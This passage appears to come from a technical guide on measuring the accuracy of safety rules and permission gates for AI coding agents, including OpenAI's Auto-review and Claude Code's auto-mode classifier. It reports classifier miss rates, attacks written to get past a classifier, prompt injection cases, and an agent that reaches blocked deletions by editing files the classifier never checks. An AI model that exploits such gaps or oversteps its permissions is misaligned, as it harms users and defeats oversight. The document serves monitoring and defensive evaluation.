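This gives every rule *a* + *b* imaginary reviews before its real ones. With Beta(6,4), each rule starts with ten of these, six of which found a wrong block. Rule C's estimate is then 10/14, or 71%, and rule D's is 186/210, or 89%, so D is now worse. The 95% range for C runs from 46% to 91%, while D's extends less than five points either side of its estimate.

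The starting distribution should be based on how the true shares vary across the rules. Suppose they average 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Then *a* + *b* is 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.15² − 1, or 9.7, which rounds to the 10 in Beta(6,4). The raw shares will vary more than the true ones because of sampling noise. With 20 reviews per rule, their standard deviation would be about 18 points, so the team has to subtract the variance due to noise before fitting the distribution. Statistical software can do both steps at once.

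When a category has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of a broader category instead. This is a cruder version of the same idea, because it switches completely from one figure to the other, whereas the beta-binomial estimate moves gradually towards a rule's own results as reviews accumulate.

Pooling is reasonable if, before seeing any reviews, nobody could have said which rules were likely to be worse. It misleads when the rules are of different kinds. Suppose a rule against wiping production databases has four reviewed blocks, all correct. With a Beta(6,4) prior, its estimated wrong-block share is 6/14, or 43%, almost entirely because of data from rules about branches and web addresses. The four reviews alone are compatible with a share between zero and 49%, and it's more honest to report that range.

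Differences in severity cause a similar error. Engineers may deliberately write a rule against catastrophic actions to fire on slight suspicion, so its true wrong-block share may be high. Pooling it with rules against less severe actions will then make its estimated share too low and theirs too high. The team can avoid this by using a separate starting distribution for each kind of rule and level of severity. However, a group of three rules provides very little evidence of how much such rules vary, so the team may have to choose a starting distribution by judgement and check how much the estimate depends on it.

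### Blocks that come in groups

The Wilson interval and the rule of three both assume that reviewed blocks are independent. Counting retries of one command as a single action removes the most obvious repeats, but different commands from the same user or looping agent may still be alike. For example, if a developer keeps only throwaway branches, nearly all of that developer's blocked branch deletions will be wrong blocks.

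Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of blocks in each group, and *ρ* is the correlation between two blocks in the same group. *ρ* is 0 if they are no more alike than blocks from different groups, and 1 if they are always both wrong or both correct. Dividing the number of reviews by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent reviews. With 200 blocks in groups of 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 200 reviews are equivalent to about 36 independent reviews. If 144 of the 200 blocks were wrong, the interval is 56% to 84%, instead of the 65% to 78% that 200 independent reviews would give.

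The effect of grouping varies widely in practice. Miller compared standard errors, the usual measure of sampling uncertainty, with and without an allowance for related questions in three language-model tests. The allowance tripled the standard error in a test with several questions about each reading passage, but increased it by only 10% in another reading test. In a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages, it multiplied the standard error by 1.88. The design effect is the square of that factor, about 3.5, so the test's 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones, and *ρ* was about 0.28.

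Miller's method works with groups of different sizes and doesn't require a guess at *ρ*. For every pair of results from the same group, it multiplies their deviations from the overall average, then adds these products to the variance. Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction still gave unreliable intervals for small samples. Of the methods they tried, only a beta-binomial model in which each group has its own true share worked at every sample size. But they generated the simulated data from that same model, which gave it an advantage.

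Selecting one block per user often avoids the problem with less reviewing. In the example above, one block from each of 36 users gives about as much information as all 200 blocks from 20 users. The team then has to weight each selected block by the number of blocks its user had.

### The worst rule on the list

Suppose a company has 50 rules, each with a true wrong-block share of 60%, and reviews 20 blocks for each. By chance alone, the worst-looking rule will more likely than not have at least 17 wrong blocks out of 20, or 85%. If the team rewrites that rule and reviews 20 new blocks, it should expect about 12 wrong blocks even if the rewrite changed nothing, and the 25-point drop would look like a success. This is *regression to the mean*. A rule that stands out in one sample usually does so partly by luck, which won't carry over to the next.

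The effect is smaller when the rules' true shares differ. If those shares follow Beta(6,4), a rule with 17 wrong blocks out of 20 has an estimated share of 23/30, or 77%. The team should expect an improvement of about eight points even if it changes nothing, so the pooled estimate is a better baseline than the raw 85%. The team could also draw a second sample from the chosen rule before changing it, and use only that sample as the "before" figure.

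Google's probation system for Tricorder analysers also picks out the worst performers. Some analysers with few clicks probably recovered without any real improvement.

### Checking every week

A team that follows a single rule can also be misled by chance if it recalculates the interval every week and acts the first time it crosses a threshold. Suppose the team tolerates a wrong-block share of 70%, and the true share is exactly 70%. The team adds the same number of reviews each week and will change the rule as soon as the 95% interval excludes 70%. The interval has a 5% chance of excluding 70% at any single check, but the chance that it has done so at least once is about 19% after ten weeks and 32% after fifty. If the team never stops checking, it is certain to change the rule eventually.

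*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) makes the same point about analysts who keep recalculating an interval and use the results to decide when to stop. A confidence sequence solves this problem. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) defines it as a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. A team can therefore check the estimate as often as it likes and stop at any time.

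*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes a way to build one from imaginary bets. For each possible wrong-block share, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on the outcome of every review, at odds that would be fair if that share were the true one. If it is the true one, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval at any moment contains all the shares against which the gambler has less than 20 units. One simple betting strategy leads to the following test, which keeps a share if

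(*n* + 1) × (probability of exactly the observed number of wrong blocks, given that share) > 0.05

For 90 wrong blocks out of 100, this gives an interval of 77% to 97%, compared with the Wilson interval of 83% to 94%. For 18 out of 20, it gives 59% to nearly 100%. The interval is wider because it allows the team to stop at any time. A team that makes decisions only once a quarter doesn't need that flexibility. It can fix the number of reviews beforehand, ignore the weekly figures and use the Wilson interval once.

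The test above works only for a plain count of wrong blocks. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* develops large-sample versions, which can cover more complicated estimates, such as some that weight cases by their chance of selection.

### Changes in the traffic or the rule

Reviewing more blocks doesn't help if the rule or the actions reaching it changed while the sample was being collected. Suppose 50% of a rule's blocks are wrong in sessions that a user is watching, and 90% are wrong in unattended sessions. In March, 80% of its blocks come from watched sessions, so 58% of all its blocks are wrong. By June, users have started leaving the agent to run alone, and only 20% of its blocks come from watched sessions. Now 82% of its blocks are wrong, although the rule and its error rate in each kind of session haven't changed. Combining equal samples from the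 two months gives 70%, which is 12 percentage points too high for March and 12 too low for June.

A team can look for such changes by comparing samples from different periods. With 100 reviews in each month, the increase of 24 points has a 95% interval of about 12 to 36 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With 20 reviews in each, the interval would run from −3 to 51 points, and the team couldn't tell whether anything had changed. Checking every rule for drift each month therefore takes far more reviews than estimating each rule's share over a year.

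Splitting the results by type of session shows whether the mix has changed or the rule is behaving differently within each type. If only the mix has changed, the team can weight the old figures of 50% and 90% by the new proportions to get 82%, without new reviews. It can use the same method to forecast the overall figure for a further rise in unattended sessions.

When engineers revise the rule itself, it is safest to restart the count. After a minor revision, the team may not want to discard 200 reviews of the old version. It can use them to set a starting distribution with the weight of ten reviews, as with Beta(6,4), so that the old results inform the early estimates but new reviews soon outweigh them. After a major revision, even the weight of ten reviews would give the old version too much influence.

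### Combining a model's grades with expert reviews

The number of expert reviews limits how precise these estimates can be. A language model can grade every block, but the share of wrongful blocks it reports is biased. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates this with a model that wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. It would report 48% of answers as correct if the true share were 30%, and 84% if the true share were 90%. Grading more answers would not reduce this bias.

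*Prediction-powered inference* uses a small set of expert reviews to measure the model's bias and subtract it:

corrected share = model's share on all blocks − (model's share − experts' share on the checked blocks)

Suppose a model grades 1,000 blocks and calls 75% of them wrong. Experts check a random 100 of the 1,000. The model had called 75 of the 100 wrong, but the experts find that only 70 were. The model overstates the share by five points, so the corrected estimate is 70%.

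The experts' reviews alone would also have given 70%, because the model happened to grade the same share of blocks as wrong in the checked sample as in the whole set. If it had graded 78 of the 100 as wrong, the corrected estimate would be 75% − 8%, or 67%. The model's grades would then be evidence that the sample contained more wrong blocks than usual, and the method would adjust for this.

The main benefit is a narrower interval. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance for yes-or-no grades. In this example it has two parts:

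- The model's share on the 900 unchecked blocks contributes 0.75 × 0.25 / 900, or 0.00021.
- The correction contributes (*d* − 0.05²) / 100, where *d* is the fraction of checked blocks on which the model and the experts disagree.

If they disagree on 9 of the 100, the second part is 0.00088. The 95% interval is then 70% plus or minus 6.5 points, compared with 9 points for the experts alone. To get an interval that narrow without the model, the team would need about 194 expert reviews. Even if the model graded an unlimited number of blocks, the margin would only fall to 5.8 points, because the 100 expert reviews limit how well the team knows the model's bias.

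A poor model can make the estimate worse. *PPI++* (2023) notes that inaccurate predictions can produce wider intervals than expert labels alone, and it adds a weight that reduces the model's influence when its grades are unreliable. Another option is the correction for reviewer error, which uses the model's two error rates. The table applies all the methods to the example and gives the margin either side of 70%:

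| Model and experts disagree on | Experts alone | Error-rate correction | Prediction-powered inference | PPI++ with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 100 blocks | 9.0 points | 8.1 points | 6.5 points | 6.0 points |
| 25 of 100 blocks | 9.0 points | 23.4 points | 10.2 points | 8.4 points |

The first row assumes that the model graded 7 correct blocks as wrong and 2 wrong blocks as correct, and the second row assumes 15 and 10. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the error-rate correction, and that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be for yes-or-no grades. In practice the team has to estimate the weight from the same few expert reviews, which makes it less reliable than the table suggests.

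*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives rules of thumb based on simulations. A model's grades are worth using if their squared correlation with human grades is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The two models in the table have values of 0.61 and 0.14. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

A correction is still needed when the model's grades agree closely with the experts'. In the 9-disagreement example, Cohen's kappa is 0.78, which researchers often call "substantial agreement". Yet treating the model's 1,000 grades as true would give an interval of 72% to 78%, which excludes the experts' 70%. Arawjo found that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". With yes-or-no grades and Cohen's kappa, some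 risk remained.

As in any audit, the expert-checked blocks must be a random sample, not a set of appeals. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) find in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that no version of the method removes the bias if a case's chance of being labeled depends on the unseen answer. They also warn that using the same labels to train a model and then to correct it makes the intervals too narrow. A team that adjusts the model's instructions until the model's grades match 100 expert reviews therefore needs a different set of reviews to measure the model's bias.

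With the basic method for combining model and human grades, the team should send experts a random sample of blocks, not only those that are hard for the model to grade. Most such methods assume a sampling plan fixed in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), although some newer ones allow earlier results to influence what people review next.

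Companies have begun to use the approach outside the laboratory. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends it to ranked results, where people grade individual documents but the score applies to a whole query, and tests it in a live product experiment. Ranked documents are in one respect easier to grade than blocked commands, because the grader can usually see everything that matters. The correction can't remove an error that the model and the expert both make, for example because neither opened a script.

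The model's error rates may also differ from one rule to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well two grading models distinguished right from wrong answers given by two other models, Gemma and Qwen. The measure, Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models' estimated accuracy with the same error rates could then make the less accurate model appear better, even when the uncertainty interval was taken into account. The same graders were more consistent on mathematics questions.

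The same reversal could happen with two safety rules. Suppose a model correctly labels 95% of wrong blocks under both rules, but mislabels correct blocks as wrong 20% of the time under rule E and 50% under rule F. If the true wrong-block shares are 70% for E and 60% for F, the shares estimated from the model's labels are 72.5% and 77%. Correcting both with error rates measured on E gives 70% for E and 76% for F, so F looks worse than E even though a smaller share of its blocks are wrong. A new version of a rule, or a new mix of traffic, could also change the model's error rates.

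Each rule therefore needs its own expert sample, and the team should draw a new one after a major change. With Arawjo's minimum of 15 labels, 40 rules would need at least 600 expert reviews. A team that can't do that many reviews could use model grades only for the rules that block most often and estimate the others from a few expert reviews and a suitable starting distribution.

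## Measuring what the rule catches and what it misses

However precisely a team estimates a rule's wrong-block share, the figure covers only the actions that the rule blocked. A decision to relax or tighten the rule also depends on how many harmful actions it stops and how many it lets through. Suppose the team in the running example is considering two new versions of its rule:

| | Wrong blocks | Correct blocks | Misses | Wrong-block share | Miss rate |
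|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule | 720 | 280 | 120 | 72% | 30% |
| Relaxed version | 320 | 180 | 220 | 64% | 55% |
| Tightened version | 1,220 | 340 | 60 | 78% | 15% |

The relaxed version has the lowest wrong-block share and the tightened version the highest. But the relaxed version lets through 100 more harmful actions a month than the current rule, and the tightened version stops 60 more. Tightening is worthwhile only if the current rule misses some harmful actions. If the month had contained only 280 harmful actions and the current rule had caught them all, its wrong-block share would still be 72%, but a stricter version could only add wrong blocks.

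### Where evidence on misses comes from

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit of passed actions | Misses in real traffic | Rare harm, unless the sample is very large |
| Incident reports | Real misses that somebody noticed | Quiet damage, such as a copied password |
| Planted cases | How the live rule handles known harmful actions | Kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant |
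| Synthetic test sets | The same, offline and in larger numbers | The mix and wording of real requests |

Incident reports take little effort to collect, but they include only the incidents someone noticed. Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate for Claude Code's classifier on 52 real actions that an employee had refused or that were flagged later. The set is small because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to capture and label the attempt. A 17% rate means nine misses in 52, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 9% to 30%. The cases also help explain why the classifier fails. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

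Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't give a miss rate, because they leave out every session the safety systems missed. Users may also choose auto mode for different kinds of work, which could account for some of the difference between the two modes.

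American hospitals use the Leapfrog test to check their prescribing software. A hospital enters orders that could seriously harm a real patient, using invented patients, and records whether an alert appears. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) gives results for 112 hospitals. On average, the software caught 98% of orders that conflicted with an allergy, 78% of those with interacting drugs and 31% of those unsuitable for the patient's age. Hospitals' overall scores ranged from 30% to 97%.

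The allergy result shows why wrong blocks and misses need separate measurements. In the outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, at least 71% of drug-allergy alerts were wrong if every appropriate override counts as a wrong alert. A hospital that looked only at that figure might remove its allergy rule, even though allergy rules missed the least in the Leapfrog test. A test containing only harmful orders can't detect wrong blocks, so software that raised an alert on every order would get a perfect score.

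Results on synthetic sets depend heavily on who wrote the cases and why. Claude Code's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, a third of its miss rate on the 52 real cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote attacks to get past the classifier, which missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic warns against treating this as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks are more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted.

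The wording of the prompt can also change what a synthetic test measures. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) examines tests of whether an agent can infer what its user has permitted. If the prompt states the permitted scope outright, the agent only has to compare its actions with the text, and the test no longer measures inference.

### Why auditing passed actions is expensive

In the running example, 120 of the 99,000 actions that passed are harmful, or one in 825. A team that reviews 825 passed actions at random has a 37% chance of finding no misses. To find 25 misses, it would need to review about 20,600 actions. At two minutes each, that would take one person almost 700 hours, and the 95% interval for the miss rate would still run from about 22% to 39%. Reviewing 100 blocked actions, by contrast, is enough to estimate the wrong-block share to within nine percentage points.

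Reviewers' mistakes also distort the estimate more in such an audit. Suppose they mistake one acceptable action in 200 for a harmful one. In 20,600 reviews, they would report about 103 false misses along with the 25 real ones, so the estimated number of misses would be about five times the true number. Someone therefore has to check every reported miss again.

The team can find misses faster by using a second, more sensitive detector to choose which actions to review. Suppose the detector flags 2,000 of the 99,000 passed actions, and these include 90 of the 120 misses. Then reviewing 400 flagged actions should find about 18 misses. But the other 97,000 actions contain the remaining 30 misses, and 400 random reviews of those actions would most likely find none. If so, by the rule of three, there could still be up to about 730 misses among them. The targeted reviews provide plenty of examples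 for improving the rule, but they don't put a useful upper limit on the total number of misses.

Verification bias can make a test seem to miss very little. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. Doctors take biopsies from 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and find disease in 50. They take biopsies from only 40 of the 400 with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had biopsies, so the 5 missed cases represent about 50, and weighting the results to account for who was biopsied lowers the figure to 57%. Cronin and Vickers also discuss a 2004 study of a cervical cancer test that found no missed cases and reported 100% sensitivity. One missed case would have reduced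 that to 70%.

The team should also check passed actions as carefully as blocked ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test looks more accurate than it is if researchers check its positive results with a better method than its negative ones. A team makes this mistake if it investigates every block but assumes that a passed action was acceptable because nobody complained.

A small audit is still useful when combined with other evidence. Suppose incident reports reveal 30 misses in the month, the rule misses 30 of 100 planted cases, and an audit of 1,000 passed actions finds none. The incidents show that the miss rate is at least 30 / 310, or about 10%. The audit implies at most about 300 misses, or a miss rate of at most about 52%. The planted cases suggest a rate of 30%, if they resemble the harmful actions in real traffic.

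### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands without asking. Actions that reach outside the sandbox, such as network calls, need approval. In Auto-review mode, a second AI agent decides whether to approve them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to Auto-review, which approves 713 and denies 7. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four denials and stops to ask the user after the other three.

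Those counts don't show how many of the denials were wrong. If none of the 720 requests was harmful, all seven were wrong. If eight were harmful and Auto-review caught seven of them, all seven were right.

OpenAI measured usability on real requests from March 2026, and Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. OpenAI measured safety mainly on synthetic cases because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the cases in which an agent overstepped, for example by weakening security settings. It denied 99.3% of the cases involving *prompt injection*, in which text planted in a file or web page contains malicious instructions for the agent.

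The 99.1% measures how often Auto-review agrees with users, because the real requests were ones that users had approved. It is a good guide to how often Auto-review blocks wrongly only if users were nearly always right, and Trębacz and colleagues say that users sometimes approve commands without fully understanding the consequences. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 approved requests were harmful. Auto-review would score 99.1% if it denied nine of the harmful requests and nothing else, but it would get the same score if it denied nine harmless requests and approved all ten harmful ones, and it would score 100% if it approved everything.

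Trębacz and colleagues also report an approval rate of 99.93% across all actions, but this rate is higher only because it includes actions inside the sandbox, which never go to Auto-review.

The recall figures depend on which cases count as harmful. The 99.3% figure covers attacks that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. With destructive deletions and data tampering included, recall falls to 90.2%, and the miss rate rises from 0.7% to 9.8%. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them not serious enough to block, and researchers often agreed. Some of these cases may well have been mislabeled. But rechecking only the misses can only raise a team's score, so the team should also recheck the cases its rule caught.

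Auto-review scored 96.1% on another test, which counts a whole session as caught if Auto-review would deny any action in it. This is an easier standard than catching the harmful action itself. A gate that denied 1% of harmless actions at random would be credited with catching 18% of sessions with 20 actions.

### A stress test of Claude Code

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart faulty services or remove stored files. Some requests name an exact target, while others are vague, such as a comment that a stale job "could use attention". Each request authorises certain targets but not others that look similar, such as another person's job with the same ticket number. The agent worked in isolated containers with simulated tools, so it couldn't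 damage anything real.

The agent attempted 253 actions that would have changed something:

| | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, passed | Acceptable, blocked | Acceptable, passed | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits it never saw | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

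Auto mode lets the agent edit files in its project without consulting the classifier, because users can review those edits later. When the usual command for removing an object or cancelling a job was missing, the agent often edited the file that listed the objects or jobs instead. This accounts for the 51 harmful edits. The 81.0% miss rate measures how much harm got past the whole system. The 70.3% rate is more appropriate for judging the classifier's rules, because no change to those rules could have stopped an edit the classifier never saw. How much the difference between the two rates matters elsewhere depends on how often real projects keep live data in such files.

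In the test, 22 of the 49 blocks (45%) were wrong, compared with 72% in the running example. The gate in the test made both kinds of error far more often, but a smaller share of its blocks were wrong because the base rate of harm was 56% instead of 0.4%. A team that compared the gates by this share would choose the less accurate one.

A language model labelled the actions, and a person who independently labelled 50 of them agreed on 44. At that rate, the person would disagree with about 30 of the 253 labels. Even if the model had counted 30 acceptable actions as misses, the miss rate would still be 76%. The 22 wrong blocks may include repeats, because 13 of them came from restarting services, where the agent retried blocked commands one at a time.

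Ji and colleagues say that their results aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4% and miss rate of 17%, because they deliberately tested ambiguous cases. Everyday traffic consists mostly of easy cases. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of routine acceptable actions but 30% of acceptable actions close to the limit of what the user permitted. If 1% of everyday acceptable actions are that close, the overall false-positive rate is about 0.4%. The same classifier would have a false-positive rate of 30% in a test that included only actions close to the limit.

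The harmful actions differ too. Anthropic's 52 had all attracted attention, while AmPermBench counts any action on an unauthorised target, and half of its requests concern low-impact targets such as local branches. Tests of Claude Code's classifier have therefore produced very different miss rates:

| Test | Harmful cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial | 1,053 | 11% |
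| Real cases from employees' sessions | 52 | 17% |
| AmPermBench, actions the classifier checked | 91 | 70% |

Changes to the classifier between tests may explain some of the spread. A company's own miss rate depends on how often its agents attempt each kind of harmful action, which none of these tests can measure. Stress tests are more useful for finding weaknesses, such as the unchecked file edits, than for estimating that rate.

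It's also worth checking which version of a gate a test used. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) ran auto mode with Claude Code's own rules but replaced the classifier's model with GPT-5.6 Luna, so its results may not apply to the product Anthropic ships.

### Estimating misses from two detectors

*Capture–recapture* offers a way to estimate misses without auditing thousands of passed actions. Petersen devised it in 1896 to count migrating fish. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what fraction of a second catch has marks. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, describe the equivalent for two people searching for the same items:

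missed by both ≈ (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both

Suppose a second detector works independently of the example rule and catches half of all harmful actions. It catches 140 of the 280 that the rule blocked and 60 of the 120 that the rule missed. The formula gives (140 × 60) / 140 = 60 harmful actions missed by both. Adding the 60 that only the second detector caught gives 120 misses for the rule, which matches the actual number.

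We can test the method on Anthropic's trial because the dangerous commands were planted, so their true number is known. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers stopped 143, including 137 that the classifier also blocked. So the classifier alone caught 800, and the testers alone caught 6. Anthropic didn't use these counts for capture–recapture, but if we do, the formula predicts that both missed (800 × 6) / 137, or about 35 commands, when they actually missed 110.

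Chance is unlikely to explain so large an error. A refined formula from Webster and Kemp gives an estimate of 41 with a standard deviation of 17, still far below 110. The method failed because the testers and the classifier tended to catch the same commands. Testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. Tester fatigue alone can't explain this, because the classifier's block rate didn't change with session length. Some commands were probably more obviously dangerous than others.

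A team using only the overlap would have estimated the classifier's miss rate at 4.2%, when it was 11%. The estimate covers only the 143 commands that people noticed, of which the classifier missed 6. If Anthropic's 52 real cases are also easier for the classifier to catch than the harmful actions that nobody noticed, its miss rate on all harmful actions is higher than 17%.

Public health researchers have the same problem when they compare disease registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that if appearing in one register makes a case more likely to appear in another, the method underestimates the total. It strongly recommends using at least three sources, which allow researchers to check for this, but found only one study that had done so. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*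 notes that researchers with only two sources cannot directly test whether those sources are independent. Webster and Kemp still consider a low estimate better than none. If both detectors tend to miss the same things, a team can treat the result as a probable minimum.

The second detector has to classify the same actions as the rule, including those the rule blocked, and should rely on different information where possible. If the rule examines only the text of a command, for example, the second detector could run the command on a disposable copy of the project and check which files changed. The company's incident reports can't serve as the second source because a blocked action never runs and so can't cause an incident, which means the overlap with the rule's blocks is always zero.

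## Deciding whether to keep, tighten, relax or retire a rule

The wrong-block share and the miss rate measure how often a rule errs, but a decision about the rule also depends on how much harm each error does. A developer might need three minutes to get past a wrong block, while a wiped production database could stop a company's work for days. A rule whose blocks are nearly always wrong may still be worth keeping if its few correct blocks prevent enough damage.

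### The break-even point

Let *C* be the cost of a wrong block, *H* the harm that a correct block averts, and *s* the share of the rule's blocks that are correct. An average block then averts *sH* of harm and costs (1 − *s*)*C*. The rule pays for itself when *sH* is larger than (1 − *s*)*C*, which rearranges to

*s* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose a wrong block costs $5, which is three minutes of a developer's time at $100 an hour. The 720 wrong blocks in the running example then cost $3,600 a month, or about $13 for each of the 280 correct blocks. The rule is worth having if the average harmful action it stops would have done more than $13 of damage. Many harmful actions cost far more than that to put right, so a rule can be worth keeping even when 72% of its blocks are wrong.

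To justify removing a rule, a team has to show that its share of correct blocks is below the break-even point. The simplest evidence is a long run of randomly chosen blocks in which reviewers find no correct ones. By the rule of three, *n* such reviews put the share of correct blocks below about 3/*n*, so the team needs roughly three divided by the break-even share:

| Harm averted by a correct block | Break-even share of correct blocks | Reviews needed, if reviewers recognise every correct block | Reviews needed, if they recognise 13.6% |
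|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 4.8% | about 60 | about 460 |
| $50,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 220,000 |

The last column applies if reviewers are as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's trial, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. Such reviewers would overlook most correct blocks, so finding none would be weaker evidence that they are rare, and the team would need about seven times as many reviews.

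The example rule makes 1,000 blocks a month, so it would take two days to make 60, two and a half years to make 30,000, and 18 years to make 220,000. Reviewing 30,000 blocks at $5 each would cost $150,000, three times the harm that one correct block averts.

These figures require 95% confidence, but a team could accept less. If it initially treats every possible share of correct blocks as equally likely and chooses the option with the lower expected loss, it could relax the $100 rule after about 20 reviews with no correct block, because it would then estimate the share of blocks that are correct at 1/22, or 4.5%. For the $50,000 rule, it would still need about 10,000 reviews. A team can therefore use reviewers' decisions to retire a rule against minor harm, often within weeks, but can seldom do so for a rule against rare, severe harm.

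Showing that a severe rule should stay takes much less evidence. If only one in 10,000 blocks were correct, a team reviewing 500 blocks would have less than a 5% chance of finding a correct one. A single correct block among the first 500 is therefore good evidence that the $50,000 rule pays for itself. The team should check that block thoroughly, since the conclusion depends on it.

### Which blocks a change would affect

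Relaxing a rule removes only some of its blocks, and tightening it adds new ones. The break-even calculation should use only the blocks that the change removes or adds, because the share of them that are wrong can differ from the rule's average.

The relaxed version of the example rule, which makes 320 wrong blocks and 180 correct ones, would free 400 acceptable actions and 100 harmful ones. Relaxing saves $2,000 in wrong blocks and is worthwhile only if the average harmful action does less than $20 of damage. The tightened version would add 500 wrong blocks and 60 correct ones, so it pays if the average harmful action does more than about $42 of damage. This table gives the monthly value of each option, meaning harm averted minus the cost of wrong blocks, with the best option in bold:

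| Harm per harmful action | Retire | Relax | Keep | Tighten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | **$0** | −$700 | −$2,200 | −$4,400 |
| $10 | $0 | **$200** | −$800 | −$2,700 |
| $30 | $0 | $3,800 | **$4,800** | $4,100 |
| $100 | $0 | $16,400 | $24,400 | **$27,900** |

The rule's wrong-block share is 72% in all four rows, but the best decision is different in each, so a team can't choose correctly from that share alone.

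A rough estimate of harm is often enough. If a team knows only that a bad deletion costs between $50 and $5,000, it can still decide to tighten the rule, because tightening is the best option across that whole range. This assumes that the extra harmful actions a stricter rule would catch are about as damaging as the ones the current rule catches. If they are milder, tightening is worth less than the table shows.

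The calculation should also leave out any action that another rule would stop anyway.

### What the formula leaves out

*H* is an average, and a few large losses can dominate it. Suppose 279 of the 280 correct blocks each prevent $20 of damage and the other prevents $50,000. The true average is about $199. A team that reviews a random 100 of the 1,000 blocks has a 90% chance of missing the $50,000 block. It would then estimate the average at $20 and see no reason to prefer the current rule to the relaxed version. Estimates of harm therefore also need to draw on past incidents and on what the rule's author feared.

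Using an average also means treating a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $50,000 as equal to a certain loss of $5. That is reasonable if the company can absorb the larger loss, but not if a single failure could bankrupt it or cause irreversible damage. A team can also experiment more boldly when its mistakes are reversible. If it relaxes a rule against deleting temporary files and that proves to be a mistake, it can restore both the rule and the files, whereas restoring a rule against data leaks doesn't make leaked data private again.

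Whether to relax a rule depends on whose losses the team counts. Suppose a leak does $50,000 of damage, $1,000 to the company and the rest to its customers. If the company counts only its own loss, the break-even share rises from 0.01% to 0.5%, and the number of reviews needed to relax the rule falls from 30,000 to about 600. The company could then relax the rule on too little evidence, with its customers bearing most of the harm.

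A rule may also prevent harmful attempts that never appear in its log. Sadowski and colleagues describe a check for a redundant piece of C++ code. After Google began showing the check's results in code review, developers stopped writing the redundant code and removed old instances, and violations in the company's codebase fell sharply. Violations of other checks also fell, or at least stopped rising. This is a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have contributed, but it fits what the Amazon researchers saw when developers learned to write compliant code.

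A rule can look useless because users have learned from it. Suppose the example rule has taught users to avoid dangerous deletions, and harmful actions have fallen from 400 a month to 40. The rule now makes 28 correct blocks and 723 wrong ones a month, so only 3.7% of its blocks are correct. That is below the 4.8% break-even share for $100 of harm, so under the formula the rule should be retired. But if the old habits returned without the rule, 400 harmful actions would do $40,000 of damage a month. With the rule in place, its 12 misses and 723 wrong blocks cost about $4,800 a month. Before retiring a rule that now makes few correct blocks, a team should find out whether users changed their behaviour because of it.

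### When users evade the gate

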